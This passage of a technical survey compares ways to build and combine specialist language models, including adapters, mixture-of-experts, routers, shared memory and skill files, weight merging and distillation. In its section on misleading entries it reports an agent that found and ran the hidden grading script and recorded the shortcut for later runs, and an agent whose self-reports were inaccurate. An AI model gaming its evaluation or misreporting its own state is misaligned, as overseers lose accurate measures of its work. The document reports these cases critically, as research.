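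In later tests, full fine-tuning usually did slightly better than LoRA. O'Neill, Jayasekara and Partridge (2026), in *Post-Training Science for Supervised Fine-Tuning*, compared the methods on nine models and four business tasks, with 5,000 examples per task. Full fine-tuning did at least as well as LoRA in all 72 matched comparisons, measured by how well each model predicted held-out replies. LoRA at rank 64 still achieved a median of 98 per cent of the improvement from full fine-tuning, and doubling the rank barely helped. In *Task Format as a Factor in Adaptation* (2026), LoRA trailed by 0.7 to 1.9 percentage points on tasks with more than 1,000 examples. The same paper reports that Biderman and colleagues found a wider gap on code and mathematics in a 2024 study. LoRA at rank 256 matched full fine-tuning when the model was learning to follow instructions, but even that rank fell short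 when the model was training on large amounts of new text.

Results on single tasks can differ widely from these averages. Laskar, Fu and TN (2026), in *Can One Adapted Model Do It All?*, trained 13 models on eight customer-support tasks. Qwen3 8B labelled call outcomes correctly 84.1 per cent of the time after full fine-tuning and 71.7 per cent with LoRA. On answering questions from a knowledge base, LoRA scored higher, with 45.8 against 39.6 for full fine-tuning. Models with similar scores can also differ internally. Shuttleworth, Andreas and colleagues (2025), in *LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning*, found that the two methods produce weight matrices with very different structure.

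### Reinforcement learning on one domain's tasks

Reinforcement learning suits domains where a program can check an answer. In a common method called group relative policy optimisation, the model writes several answers to the same problem, and the checker gives each a reward *r*ᵢ of 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong. Each answer then gets an advantage

*A*ᵢ = (*r*ᵢ − mean reward) / standard deviation of the rewards

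and training makes answers with a positive advantage more probable and the rest less so. If two answers in a group of eight are right, each right answer gets about +1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. If all eight are wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from that problem.

Whether the training changes all the weights or only an adapter determines what stays fixed and what the developer must store. The extra computation goes into generating answers. Thinking Machines used about 10,000 mathematics problems with 32 answers each, so the model had to generate about 320,000 answers, many of them long. Nobody has to write example solutions, but somebody has to supply the problems and a reliable checker, which is much easier for arithmetic than for legal advice.

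Small adapters work especially well here because the feedback contains so little information. If each answer provides one bit, right or wrong, the whole run provides 320,000 bits, while even a rank-1 adapter for an 8-billion-weight Llama model has 3 million weights. Thinking Machines found that rank-1 adapters matched full fine-tuning on mathematics. *Plasticity vs. Rigidity* (2026) used LoRA to run such training on a single 48 GB processor, which had too little memory for full fine-tuning.

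Kazakov and Javat also found that a low-rank adapter could match full fine-tuning, but their high-rank adapter did much worse. On hard mathematics problems, Qwen3 8B scored 79 per cent with a rank-1 adapter and 77 per cent with full fine-tuning, a difference well within the variation between runs. With a rank-128 adapter, it scored under 5 per cent. Thinking Machines saw no such collapse with the same model and rank, and Kazakov and Javat attributed the difference to the combination of batch size, learning-rate schedule and length of training. Low rank fell short on logic puzzles, where a rank-8 adapter scored 11.8 per cent and full fine-tuning 19.1 per cent, in one run each. The claim that LoRA matches full training in reinforcement learning is therefore well supported only for mathematics.

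The choice of common model mattered more than the choice of adapter. With the same recipe and problems, no adapter got Llama 3.1 8B above 4 per cent. Kazakov and Javat suspect that Qwen3's larger pretraining helped, although the models differ in other ways. Reinforcement learning can only strengthen answers that the common model already produces some of the time.

### Specialists inside one network

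Adapters leave the specialists separate, and each request normally uses one of them. A mixture-of-experts model instead holds several experts in one network and can combine them within a single answer. Each layer of a standard language model has an attention part and a feed-forward part, which processes each token by itself. A mixture-of-experts layer has several feed-forward parts side by side, the experts, and a small router that scores them for every token. The layer runs only the *k* experts with the highest scores and adds up their outputs:

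*y* = Σ *p*ᵢ*E*ᵢ(*x*)

where *E*ᵢ(*x*) is the output of expert *i* and *p*ᵢ is its share of the total, computed from its score. An expert of this kind is a component and cannot answer a request alone. When developers train all the experts together, they seldom end up matching subjects such as law or medicine.

In *Branch-Train-MiX*, Sukhbaatar, Golovneva and colleagues (2024) trained experts on chosen subjects before joining them into one model. They trained three copies of Llama-2 7B separately, one each on mathematics, code and Wikipedia. They then placed the feed-forward parts of the copies and the original side by side as experts, averaged the remaining weights, and trained the joined model on 80 billion more tokens of mixed data. It averaged 47.9 across a range of benchmarks, compared with 40.7 for the original model and 44.5 for a single ordinary model trained on the same data.

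In the joint stage, the router also sent so little to the code expert that the expert hardly contributed. This is a weakness of learned routing, because an expert that the router never selects gets no feedback to improve from. Adding a training term that encourages the router to use the experts evenly made the code expert active again. In a shorter comparison, the term raised the score on one coding test from 19.5 to 27.4 but lowered a mathematics score from 34.6 to 29.8.

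Joint training requires all the data in one place, which a hospital or a publisher may not allow. *FlexOlmo* (Shi, Bhagia and colleagues, 2025) avoids this requirement. Each data owner receives the same public model, which has 7 billion weights and was trained on a trillion tokens. The owner adds a second expert beside the public one and trains only that expert and its entry in the router, on 50 billion tokens. Because every new expert is trained to work with the same frozen public expert, the new experts can later work together without having been trained together. An expert's router entry starts as an average of numerical summaries of its owner's documents, and the router favours experts whose entries best match the current token.

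With seven added experts, the joined model averaged 52.4 across 31 tasks, compared with 42.4 for the public model and 47.6 for the best earlier method of combining separately trained models. In a smaller version with three added experts, leaving out the frozen partner during training cut the average from 46.7 to 38.8. An owner can also withdraw their expert later. Removing the news expert lowered scores on writing news but hardly affected unrelated tasks.

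Freezing all the shared parts of the model fails when specialists have to learn new behaviour as well as new text. In *Train Separately, Merge Together*, Morrison, Adhikesaven and colleagues (2026) found that an expert for using software tools scored 20.3 with the shared parts frozen, barely above the untrained model. It scored 46.4 when training could also change the layers that read and write tokens, which matter because tool calls use new symbols. Reinforcement learning required unfreezing more of the shared parts, including the attention layers. The researchers therefore unfroze the shared parts in stages and averaged the resulting versions when they combined the experts.

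Their model, which combines the original with experts for mathematics, code, tool use and safety, scored 49.1 overall. Retraining one model on all four domains gave 47.8, or 50.5 if the retraining started from an earlier stage and repeated more of the work. A better code expert later raised the code score by 16.5 points, and no other domain lost more than half a point. This is good evidence that developers can update one part without harming the others, at least with five experts, counting the original.

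Running the model takes more computation than the design suggests. Almost all the experts had to run for each token, because the mathematics score fell from 55.1 with four of the five active to 19.5 with three. Each added expert also makes the whole model larger.

### Sending a request to the right specialist

When specialists are separate models or adapters, the router has to choose among them before any of them answers. It can be a language model that identifies the subject of the request, or a classifier trained to predict which specialist will answer correctly. A nearest-neighbour router looks up similar past requests and picks the specialist that did best on them.

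Sending a task to the wrong specialist can give worse results than using the common model alone. Laskar and colleagues' specialist in chatbot replies scored 42.3 on its own task, but only 18.1 on answering questions and 14.4 on summarising dialogues. The common model, Qwen3 8B, scored 49.0 and 38.2 on those two tasks without any specialisation. When a router has low confidence in its choice of specialist, it would therefore be better to use the common model.

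The damage is smaller when specialists do similar work. A specialist in listing follow-up tasks from a call scored 57.1 on meeting summaries, compared with 67.1 for the specialist in that task. In *Inherited Adapter Experts for Replay-Free Domain-Incremental Learning* (2026), image classifiers trained on different kinds of pictures often labelled a misrouted image correctly, and routing errors reduced accuracy only slightly. Routing errors can do much more harm with text specialists. When Shi and colleagues tried two language models as routers for the same set of specialists, the mathematics score was 41.5 with one and 21.5 with the other.

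No single specialist is the right choice for a request that spans two domains, such as the question about the hospital and the missed drug interaction. Belova and colleagues would have their orchestrator split the request, whereas a mixture-of-experts model can send different tokens to different experts and combine several experts' outputs for the same token. There is some indirect evidence that combining experts helps. On nine multiple-choice tests, the public model behind FlexOlmo scored 68.4 and three specialists each scored lower alone, but the combined model scored 71.0. Those tests do not include questions that need two professions at once, so it is not known how well either approach would handle the hospital question.

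Routers make many more mistakes when a request doesn't make its subject clear. *Adaptive Minds* (2025) reports 98.3 per cent correct routing on 60 handwritten requests with clear signs of their domain, and 93 to 97 per cent on test sets with telltale words such as "redact". On requests to call a software function that gave no hint of the domain, the router chose the matching specialist 1 per cent of the time. Routers inside a network can also become less accurate during further training. In *Upcycling Language Models for Multiple Specialized Domains* (2026), one mixture-of-experts model included the right expert for 63 per cent of legal inputs before further training and 51 per cent afterwards. For biomedical inputs, the figure fell from 61 to 43 per cent. Training the router with domain labels prevented the decline.

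Larger studies measure whether the chosen model answers correctly. *The Routing Plateau* (Lu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested 21 routers on five benchmarks. The best fell 10.6 to 29.4 percentage points short of an ideal router, which picks a model with a right answer whenever one exists. Simple nearest-neighbour lookup did about as well as more elaborate methods, and more data, larger text encoders and further training together added only 1.24 points on average. The shortfall came mostly from questions that few of the models could answer. Lu and colleagues conclude that routers mainly learn which models are good overall rather than which will succeed on a particular question.

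*LLMRouterBench* (2026), a test with 33 models and 21 datasets, helps to separate these two skills. *Opportunity Is Not Realizability* (2026) quotes its averages: the best single model scored 68.0 and the best router 71.9. Choosing the best model with hindsight gave 73.1 when done for each dataset and 91.6 when done for each question. Routers already capture most of the gain from matching models to broad kinds of question. But the models in these studies were not specialists made from one base, and with real specialists, choosing the right one could matter much more.

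### Which costs fall and which remain

A developer who has a good common model can now train and store a specialist with little compute and storage. The specialist needs the least training when it mostly has to learn a format, a style or a narrow procedure, and more when it has to learn a large body of new knowledge. FlexOlmo trained each expert on a twentieth as many tokens as its public model, so twenty such experts would need as much training text as the public model did.

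Cheaper training hasn't made good domain data any cheaper, and training without such data can make a model worse. Laskar and colleagues had only 200 simulated examples for their question-answering task, while the test questions came with answers written by experts. Qwen3 8B scored 49.0 before training on these examples and lower afterwards, with either method. O'Neill and colleagues got their strong LoRA results with unusually good examples. For each task, they built an evaluation with the customer, then had a model revise each example until it passed. This work must be repeated for every new domain.

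Each specialist also needs its own test. O'Neill and colleagues found that a model's error in predicting text was a reliable guide to quality when comparing versions of one model trained in the same way, but not when comparing model families. On some tasks, Llama models predicted the reference replies better than Qwen models of similar size but performed worse. A developer choosing a base for a medical specialist therefore has to test the candidates directly on medical work.

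A larger collection of specialists takes more work to maintain. In Morrison and colleagues' design, adding a domain means training only one new expert and the router. If a developer adds ten domains one at a time, retraining on everything each time takes 1 + 2 + … + 10 = 55 rounds of domain training, while training separate experts takes ten. But each new specialist adds another way for the router to make mistakes, and replacing the original model currently means retraining all the experts.

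## Sharing knowledge outside the model: graphs, memories and skill files

Retraining is an expensive way to pass on a small lesson. If a hospital's laboratory started to report a blood test in different units, a developer would have to retrain and retest five specialist models to put that fact into their weights. A shared store would need only one new entry, which every system that reads the store could use the same day. The entry also remains usable if the developer replaces the common model, whereas an adapter works only with the common model it came from. But an entry helps only if software retrieves it for the right model and the model uses it sensibly.

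### From one agent's lesson to another's prompt

*Forage V2* (Xie, 2026) describes a simple store of this kind. Language-model agents collect data from the web and, after each run, write down what they learned in short text files. One example is a warning that the column headings in Wikipedia's tables of graphics cards vary between product series. The file has a name, a scope (here, web scraping), a one-line summary and the details. Before the next run, software compiles an index of all the files and adds it to every agent's instructions. The entries are advisory, so an agent can read one and decide not to follow it. When a later run reaches a different conclusion on the same point, the software saves the new version beside the old one. This preserves the full history, but the next agent has to decide which version to trust.

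Nie, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Synergy*, instead attach scores to each entry. After a task, their software saves a record of what the user wanted, the steps the agent took, and a digest of the whole attempt. When a similar request arrives, the software inserts the most promising records into the prompt, so the model doesn't have to think of looking for them. A separate language model then judges the new attempt as −1, 0 or 1 on five counts, such as whether the agent understood the request and whether it worked efficiently. On a benchmark the judgement can come from the test's own checker. In ordinary use nobody marks the work, so the judge infers the result from the next few messages and attaches a confidence *c* between 0 and 1. For every record that the agent used, each score *Q* then changes to

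(1 − *αc*)·*Q* + *αc*·*r*

where *r* is the judgement and *α* sets how fast scores move. Take *α* = 0.5 and a new record with a score of 0. If its first reuse goes well and the judge's confidence is 0.8, the score rises to 0.4. If the second goes badly and the judge is certain, it falls to −0.3. A record therefore earns its score from the help it gives later, and the success of the attempt it came from doesn't count.

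The software ranks the records by combining this score with the similarity of the request and a bonus for records that agents have seldom tried. The bonus is proportional to √(ln *N*/*n*), where *N* is the total number of times agents have used the candidates and *n* is the number of times they have used this one. After 100 total uses, the bonus for a record used once is about seven times as large as that for a record used 50 times. Without the bonus, agents might never try new records that are better than the early ones. A useless record can still gain credit from a good one in the same prompt, because all the records in a prompt receive the same judgement, until agents have used the two separately.

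### One graph for many methods

Entries in Hyperon's Atomspace have an explicit structure because it has to serve logical inference and evolutionary program search as well as neural networks, and a logic engine can do little with free text. Nodes represent things, links represent relations, and both can carry types and weights, such as a probability. Unlike a link in an ordinary graph, which joins two nodes, an Atomspace link can join any number of nodes and can also point to other links. It can therefore represent "Anna doubts that drug A blocks enzyme B" as a relation between Anna and the whole claim about the drug.

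Programs query the graph by matching patterns, using MeTTa, a language the Hyperon team designed for this purpose. In an example from Goertzel and colleagues, the graph records that Sam is a frog, Tom is a cat and Sophia is a robot. The query "$x is a robot", where $x is a blank, is paired with the answer template "I know $x the robot" and returns "I know Sophia the robot". Stored entries can contain blanks too, so a program can match a general rule against a particular case. Potapov writes that no existing query engine supported this, which is one reason the team built its own store. MeTTa programs are themselves part of the graph, so a reasoning component can inspect and rewrite a program that the evolutionary search has produced, which it could not easily do with ordinary Python code.

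This is the technical basis for cognitive synergy, the hope that one method can take over where another gets stuck. For instance, an evolutionary search might stall among thousands of candidate programs for predicting lifespan, and the logic engine might then use facts in the graph to rule out most of them. Only an experiment can show whether such a combination achieves more than the sum of its parts. In *Seeding RSI Toward ASI*, Goertzel proposes a sensible one, which tests the system with neither of two mechanisms, with each alone, and with both. If one mechanism adds 3 points, the other adds 2 and both together add 9, synergy accounts for 4 of the 9.

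Twenty mechanisms can be combined in over a million ways, so Goertzel would mostly add them one at a time. He expects any worthwhile mechanism to help on some tests on its own, but he also expects occasional jumps in performance that no smaller set of mechanisms would produce. The second expectation makes the idea hard to refute, since a poor result could always mean a mechanism is still missing.

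The software has advanced more than the evidence. By 2023 the team had a working language and a formal definition of it. Researchers had connected the graph in the older OpenCog to a neural-network library, but the combination was slow, which helped motivate the rewrite. Hyperon Alpha 1 came out on 13 November 2025, according to *What exactly did SingularityNET and the ASI Alliance announce at Web Summit*. The ASI Alliance, which released it, called the new Atomspace extremely fast and scalable but gave no figures. It described the software as fast on sparse, pattern-heavy tasks and left denser workloads to later modules. The Hyperon forum describes one source of the speed, an engine called MORK that keeps the graph in the computer's working memory.

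In 2026 the team began experimenting with OmegaClaw agents, in which a language model conducts the conversation and the Atomspace serves as its memory. In *Wild Times in the AGI Lab*, Goertzel writes that these agents make "rather light use" of Hyperon's symbolic reasoning and lack most of its other components. He reports lively conversations with one of them but no benchmark results. The team has not yet finished a set of tests, and Goertzel acknowledges that the mechanisms "might fail to synergize". The larger claim, that many different methods gain from sharing the Atomspace, has not been measured.

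### Exact names or learned vectors

The Princeton group's knowledge graphs depend on agreed names, with one entry for each concept and a fixed meaning for each kind of link. Software can follow the links exactly, and an expert can check them one by one. But the group mainly uses its graphs to generate training problems, so correcting a link changes a specialist model's answers only after the developer retrains the model. A correction in the Atomspace, by contrast, takes effect at the next query.

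Drexler's 2021 report *QNRs: Toward Language for Intelligent Machines* proposed a corpus without fixed names, made of quasilinguistic neural representations (QNRs). Each QNR is a graph, structured much like a sentence, but its nodes carry vectors (lists of numbers that a neural network has learned) instead of words. Two names for the same disease would have nearly the same vector, while a hospital discharge and the discharge of a debt would have very different ones. Machines would translate existing writing into this form, compare and merge the claims, and add their own. The corpus would serve as both a literature and a memory that systems could search by meaning.

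Drexler supports his case with design arguments but doesn't test such a corpus. Only networks that have learned to read its vectors can use them, so replacing the network could require converting the whole corpus. Recent experiments with language-model agents mostly use plain text, which any language model can read and a person can correct.

### Inheriting another agent's experience

Nie and colleagues tested whether one agent's records help another on the OneMillion Benchmark, a set of knowledge-work tasks in five fields. They compared an agent that had no records with an identical new agent that started with records from earlier runs of the same benchmark. Scores improved in every field, and the overall mean rose from 20.64 to 48.44. The share of tasks passed rose from 3.79 to 23.51 per cent, while the share with negative scores, meaning the agent did worse than if it had done nothing,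 fell from 21.28 to 3.78 per cent.

| Field | Score without records | Score with records |
|---|---|---|
| Healthcare | 27.72 | 60.37 |
| Economics and finance | 14.49 | 44.84 |
| Natural science | 19.00 | 46.66 |
| Industry | 22.86 | 49.09 |
| Law | 17.98 | 40.10 |

Nie and colleagues take this breadth as a sign that the records contain general strategies, such as how to divide up a task or recover from an error. Their design can't establish that, because the records came from the same benchmark as the test tasks, so the agent could use law records for law tasks. It may even have had records of the same tasks it was tested on, since the paper describes no held-out ones. To measure transfer between fields, the researchers would have to give an agent only the healthcare records and then test it on law. They acknowledge that they tested transfer only within a benchmark.

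Repetition is an even bigger issue in the single-agent tests. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 software problems, an agent built on Alibaba's Qwen 3.5 improved from 63.0 to 82.6 per cent over 15 passes through the same problems. From the second pass on, the store already held an attempt at each problem. The improvement is encouraging for a company whose work is repetitive, but it is weak evidence that the agent would do better on new problems.

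Xie passed notes from a stronger Anthropic model, Claude Opus 4.6, to a weaker one, Claude Sonnet 4.6. The task was to list every desktop graphics card that NVIDIA released from 1990 to 2024. One agent estimated how many cards there were and measured progress, while another wrote the programs that collected them. Six runs with Opus produced 54 notes. Sonnet then made six runs without the notes and six that started with them.

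With the notes, Sonnet's average cost per run fell from $9.40 to $5.13, and the number of rounds of work from 7.0 to 4.5. Reported coverage rose from 93.1 to 98.6 per cent, close to Opus's 99.7 per cent. The cost is better evidence than the coverage, because each run measured coverage against its own estimate of the total. Those estimates ranged from 320 to 411 without the notes and from 266 to 359 with them. An agent that found 266 products would report complete coverage against the lowest estimate, but only 83 per cent against an estimate of 320. The notes also supplied some of the answer, because Sonnet used them to start from a ready-made product list and so avoided the Wikipedia tables that had caused most of its earlier mistakes. The experiment therefore shows one model reusing another's work on the same task, and Xie claims no transfer to other domains.

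The notes helped less with hard reasoning. On a difficult mathematics question, five of six runs with notes produced a result, compared with four of six without. The runs that produced a result averaged 89.9 with notes and 97.5 without, on criteria the agents set themselves. If failed runs count as zero, the averages are 75 with notes and 65 without, a difference that a single run could account for.

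### Skill files under controlled conditions

A skill file contains written instructions for a kind of task, often with scripts and templates in the same folder. *SkillsBench* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested such files on 87 tasks in eight fields, using 18 combinations of a model and a harness, the software that gives a model its tools and files. Each combination attempted each task three times with the skill files and three times without, and an automatic check marked each result. People had written the files independently of the tasks, and the researchers rejected any files that gave away a solution.

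The files raised the average pass rate from 33.9 to 50.5 per cent. Every combination improved, by 4.1 to 25.7 percentage points. The gain was largest in natural science, at 28.8 points, and smallest in mathematics and operations research, at 9.7. Li and colleagues suggest that models benefit most where their training covered little of the specialised procedure. The comparison had no control using irrelevant text of the same length, but it is still the strongest evidence here that know-how written once can help many models. The evidence is for reuse within a domain, because each task came with files meant for that kind of work.

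Agents did much worse with files they wrote themselves. On the three combinations Li and colleagues tested this way, pass rates were 8.1 to 11.5 points lower than those of agents with no files at all. Some agents never found the files they had written, others spent effort on writing files that they needed for the task itself, and some files presented errors as fact. *SkillGenBench* (2026) points out that these agents wrote their files for a single known task and used them immediately, unlike agents building a library for future work.

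Later methods suggest that models can write useful skill files if they can revise them. *Skill∞* (2026) reports a 60.7 per cent pass rate on SkillsBench with automatically improved files, compared with 56.4 for human-written files and 45.5 for none. Its files are specific to each task, so the result doesn't extend to unfamiliar tasks. *SkillOS* (2026) trains a separate model, the curator, to maintain the store of files. The curator has 8 billion weights and gave better results than a far stronger model without that training. On simulated household tasks, training the curator added 9.5 points when Gemini 2.5 Pro carried out the tasks and 7.9 when a small Qwen model did.

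### How entries mislead

False entries can look like useful ones. In an early version of Xie's system, the collecting agent found and ran the hidden script that marked its work. It then recorded the script's checks as a lesson, and later runs inherited the shortcut. Xie discarded those runs and moved the agents into separate workspaces. Scoring entries by results, as Synergy does, could have made matters worse, because every run that used the shortcut would have passed.

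An agent may also be poor at auditing its own entries. Goertzel describes an OmegaClaw agent that recorded seven beliefs about itself and found none of them inflated. A colleague's challenge then revealed that five were, though the agent later put the number at two. This discrepancy is another reason not to rely on self-reports. The agent proposed comparing different parts of the store on a schedule, whether or not it had noticed a conflict, and Goertzel agreed. When he asked a few days later, the agent said it had built these checks but was not yet running them continuously.

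Entries can become false because the world changes. One of Xie's notes records that a large database of graphics cards blocks automated access. If the site's owner lifted the block, agents that trusted the note would keep avoiding a good source and would never discover the error. Xie tested only tasks with static information, so the experiment doesn't measure how quickly such notes lose their value.

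The word "product" was ambiguous even within Xie's single task. Six runs of the same model, Opus, produced totals from 265 to 303 because they differed on whether to count a rebadged card or a version with different memory separately. Sonnet's last three runs with notes all arrived at 266. Xie presents this as agreement between independent runs, but the agent in the final run cited earlier entries to support that figure, so the runs were not fully independent. A store can also standardise a definition that doesn't suit every reader. A purchasing specialist may need each memory version listed separately, while a chip design specialist may not.

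Even a correct entry can do harm when an agent applies it in the wrong place. In the test by Li and colleagues, human-written files lowered the pass rate on 13 of the 87 tasks, by up to 7.4 points. Some files led agents into needlessly heavy procedures, and others replaced a better method the agent would have used by default. Li and colleagues recommend that every file state where it applies and offer a simpler fallback. Agents also differ in how closely they follow the files. Shaposhnikov, Gorinova and colleagues (2026) tested about 500 skills with 19 combinations of agent and model in *A Framework for Evaluating Agentic Skills at Scale*. The best combination scored 88 out of 100 for following the files, and several scored below 60. The researchers work for Tessl, which runs a registry of skills, and a language model graded the results. If the pattern holds, correcting a shared file will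 fix some specialists but change others little.

More material doesn't always help. In SkillsBench, scores rose by 19.0 points on tasks with two or three skill files and by 10.1 on tasks with four or more. Compact files added 19.0 points and exhaustive ones 0.7. These comparisons involve different tasks, so difficulty may explain part of the differences. Public collections have grown far beyond what an agent could read. Li and colleagues counted about two million skill files in spring 2026, compared with 37,000 in January. At the median length of about 1,200 tokens, reading them all would take about 2.4 billion tokens.

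Xie's agents can still read a complete index, but at nine new notes per run the index would have about 900 entries after a hundred runs. Synergy merges near-duplicates, and its scores kept rising through 15 passes on the software problems, so growth did no visible harm there. But all of those records concerned one kind of work. Neither experiment measured how well search works in a large store covering many fields, where a query about "discharge" could return both hospital and court notes.

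## Combining specialists into one model again

Many developers consolidate their specialists, combining them into one model meant to do the work of all of them. They then have only one model to store and no router to maintain. The need for this is clearest on phones. Alibaba's *MNN-Pocket-0.3B Technical Report* (2026) describes a model with 300 million weights that learned from four specialists, in knowledge, instruction following, mathematics and code. It takes up 173 MB, while four separate models would have exceeded the company's memory limit of 300 MB.

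Consolidation can also bring what specialists learn back into the common model. If a developer makes the next round of specialists from the consolidated model, a new legal specialist starts with whatever the medical one learned.

*Motif 3* (2026), Motif Technologies' report on a Korean model with 314 billion weights, gives practical reasons for training specialists first instead of training one model on every domain from the start. The programs that check answers work at very different speeds. On some tasks the model may work in a terminal for up to an hour before it gets a score, while software can check many mathematical answers at once. Mixing such tasks in one run would also tie unrelated failures together. The company therefore sorted 13 kinds of task into six runs of reinforcement learning, and made a seventh specialist, in software engineering, by fine-tuning on worked examples.

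### Adding up the changes

The simplest way to combine specialists is to do arithmetic on their weights. If *θ*₀ stands for all the weights of the common model and *θ*ᵢ for those of specialist *i*, the task vector

*τ*ᵢ = *θ*ᵢ − *θ*₀

records how much training changed each weight. A merged model adds these changes back to the common model:

*θ* = *θ*₀ + Σ *λ*ᵢ*τ*ᵢ

where *λ*ᵢ sets how much of specialist *i*'s change to include. Ilharco and colleagues introduced the method in *Editing Models with Task Arithmetic* (2022). It involves no training. Xie, Friedman and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Self-Distillation for Multi-Teacher Capability Merging*, a study from Apple and Duke University, put the arithmetic at a few minutes on an ordinary processor, although choosing good values of *λ* takes further testing.

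Suppose a model had only two weights, and training two specialists from it changed those weights by (2, 1) and (2, −1). With *λ* = ½ for each, the merged change is (2, 0), which keeps the change the specialists share but cancels their opposite changes to the second weight. If those opposite changes made one specialist good at dosing and the other good at contracts, the merged model has lost both skills.

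Adding the vectors in full doesn't help, because (4, 0) goes twice as far in the shared direction as either specialist did. But adding in full works for specialists that changed different weights. The vectors (2, 0) and (0, 2) add up to (2, 2), which keeps both changes in full, while their average, (1, 1), halves them. Real task vectors contain both shared and separate changes, so no single value of *λ* suits all of a model's weights.

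Setting *λ* too high can make a merged model perform worse. In *Strong Starts, Simple Recipes*, Chang, Wu and colleagues (2026) merged five specialists made from one model that handles both images and text. With *λ* = 0.2 for each, the merged model averaged 67.6 on 19 benchmarks. Doubling every *λ* cut the average to 61.2 and lengthened the typical answer from 787 tokens to 6,587.

Combining specialists' weights depends on the specialists having started from the same model. A network's design doesn't determine which hidden unit computes which feature. One network might respond to drug names with its fifth unit and to dates with its ninth, while another, trained from different random weights, does the reverse. Both work equally well, but averaging their weights produces two units that each partly compute both features. Specialists copied from one model start with the same features in the same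 units, and a modest amount of further training usually doesn't change that.

Several refinements try to reduce the clashes. TIES keeps only the largest changes in each task vector. Where specialists change a weight in opposite directions, it keeps only the changes in the direction with the larger total. DARE deletes changes at random and enlarges the rest to compensate. Chang and colleagues found that deleting 30 to 90 per cent of the changes this way moved the merged model's score by no more than half a point, which suggests that much of a task vector is redundant.

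### How far the specialists have moved

To compare results, researchers usually report recovery, the share of the specialists' gain that the combined model keeps. If the common model scores 60, the specialists average 70 in their own domains and the combined model scores 69, recovery is 90 per cent.

Merging can recover almost all of the specialists' gains. Xie and colleagues used reinforcement learning to make sets of three specialists from each of four small models. With an 8-billion-weight model, merging recovered 99.0 per cent of the gain, averaged over two sets. The merged model's attention weights differed from the original's by less than 0.7 per cent. With a 1.7-billion-weight model, merging recovered 87.3 per cent.

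The mix of specialists also mattered, and the more similar set merged less well. Across the four models, merging recovered 96.6 per cent when the specialists covered mathematics, instruction following and database queries, but 87.9 per cent when all three did multi-step agent work (household tasks, online shopping and database queries). Xie and colleagues attribute the lower figure to interference. The three agents probably needed the same weights for somewhat different purposes.

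Merging does much worse when specialists have moved a long way from their starting point. In *Branch and Consolidate*, Liang, Qu and colleagues (2026) merged six specialists made from a 35-billion-weight model at the Chinese video company Kuaishou, each trained with large-scale fine-tuning and then reinforcement learning. A plain average recovered 24.1 per cent of the specialists' gain, and TIES, the best merging method the team tried, recovered 42.3 per cent. On general reasoning and on multi-step business tasks, the plain average scored below the common model.

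Liang and colleagues measured the drift by comparing each specialist's predictions with the common model's. At each point in an answer, they listed the 32 most probable next tokens for each of the two models and counted how many appeared on both lists. The overlap was 85.5 per cent for the perception specialist and 68.8 per cent for the general reasoning specialist.

They also moved the common model's weights in a straight line towards each specialist and tested it along the way. Business understanding improved early on this path. Performance on general reasoning and multi-step tasks barely improved, or got worse, until the weights were close to the specialist's. This explains why the plain average failed. It gave the common model and each of the six specialists a weight of one seventh, so it moved only a seventh of the way towards each specialist, except where the specialists shared changes.

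By the same reasoning, a plain average should get worse as the number of specialists grows, because with twelve of them each one's share would fall to a thirteenth. There is little evidence on the effect of number alone. Recovery falls from Xie and colleagues' three specialists to Liang and colleagues' six, but the two studies differ in almost everything else. Chang and colleagues' merge of five specialists closed 74 per cent of the gap between the common model and the best specialist in each domain. A second merge, of four narrower specialists, closed only about 60 per cent. How each specialist was made seems to matter at least as much as how many there are.

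### One student, several teachers

Distillation trains one model, the student, to reproduce the output probabilities of another, the teacher. In the older form, the teacher generates answers and the student learns to imitate them. Because the student trains only on good answers, it isn't taught how to continue after its own mistakes. In on-policy distillation, the student generates the answer and the teacher scores each token.

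With several teachers, the developer first branches specialists from one checkpoint (a saved state of a model) and trains each on its own domain. The student starts as the same checkpoint or as a merge of the specialists. It writes answers to questions from all the domains, and software sends each answer to the specialist for that domain. The specialist computes the probability it would have assigned to each token, given what the student had written before it. Training then adjusts the student, and the cycle repeats with new answers.

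For a token that the student chose, the signal is

log π_teacher − log π_student

where each π is the probability that the model gave to that token. Suppose the student is answering a question about a drug interaction, and the next word could be "stop", "continue" or "reduce".

| Next word | Student | Medical teacher | Signal |
|---|---|---|---|
| stop | 0.3 | 0.6 | +0.69 |
| continue | 0.4 | 0.1 | −1.39 |
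| reduce | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0 |

If the student wrote "stop", training makes that word more probable in this position. If it wrote "continue", training makes that word less probable, with an update twice as strong. The two models already give "reduce" the same probability.

The full objective is the reverse Kullback–Leibler divergence, which covers every possible next token *v*:

Σᵥ π_student(*v*) · log [π_student(*v*) / π_teacher(*v*)]

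It equals the average signal, weighted by the student's own probabilities, with the sign reversed. In the example, this is −(0.3 × 0.69 − 0.4 × 1.39) = 0.35. It is zero only when the two models assign the same probability to every token. Because the weights come from the student, the penalty is largest for words to which the student assigns a high probability and the teacher a low one. Copying probabilities this closely can also transfer unintended traits.

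Motif Technologies used only the signal for the token that the student wrote, which takes little computation but is noisy. Upstage's *Solar Open 2 Technical Report* (2026), on another Korean model, describes computing the whole sum over all 196,608 tokens in the vocabulary. Chang and colleagues compared the two approaches from the same starting point. After 50 updates, the single-token signal had raised the average score by 0.5 points, and signals covering at least the 16 most likely tokens had raised it by 1.7 to 2.0. The fuller signal seems well worth the extra computation.

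Upstage used twelve specialists as teachers, each with 250 billion weights. Three worked on reasoning, five on agent tasks such as coding and search, and four on behaviour, including safety and knowing when not to answer. The processors could not hold all twelve at once, so the company kept one there at a time and stored the rest in ordinary memory. It grouped the questions by teacher to avoid constant swapping. Each answer goes to only one teacher, so the total teacher computation depends on the number of answers, not the number of teachers. This could make it easier to keep adding specialists, though each one still takes up storage and needs its own questions.

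### How much the student keeps

In its basic form, the method recovered only 30.0 per cent of the gain from Liang and colleagues' six specialists, less than TIES had recovered without any training. One cause was that answers to multi-step business tasks averaged 5,400 tokens and perception answers 1,100, so averaging over tokens gave the business tasks nearly five times the influence. Even so, the score on the business tasks fell below the common model's.

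Their own version starts the student from the plain average of all the models, which is a poor final model but agrees better with every specialist than the common model does. The student trains only on questions that the specialist got right and the common model got wrong, plus some that the common model could already answer. Every specialist counts equally, however long its answers are. A frozen copy of the starting average serves as an extra teacher to keep the student from drifting too far. This version recovered 91.3 per cent. Starting from the common model instead lowered the figure to 71.4 per cent, and choosing questions at random lowered it to 77.4. Either averaging over tokens or leaving out the frozen copy lowered it to about 61.

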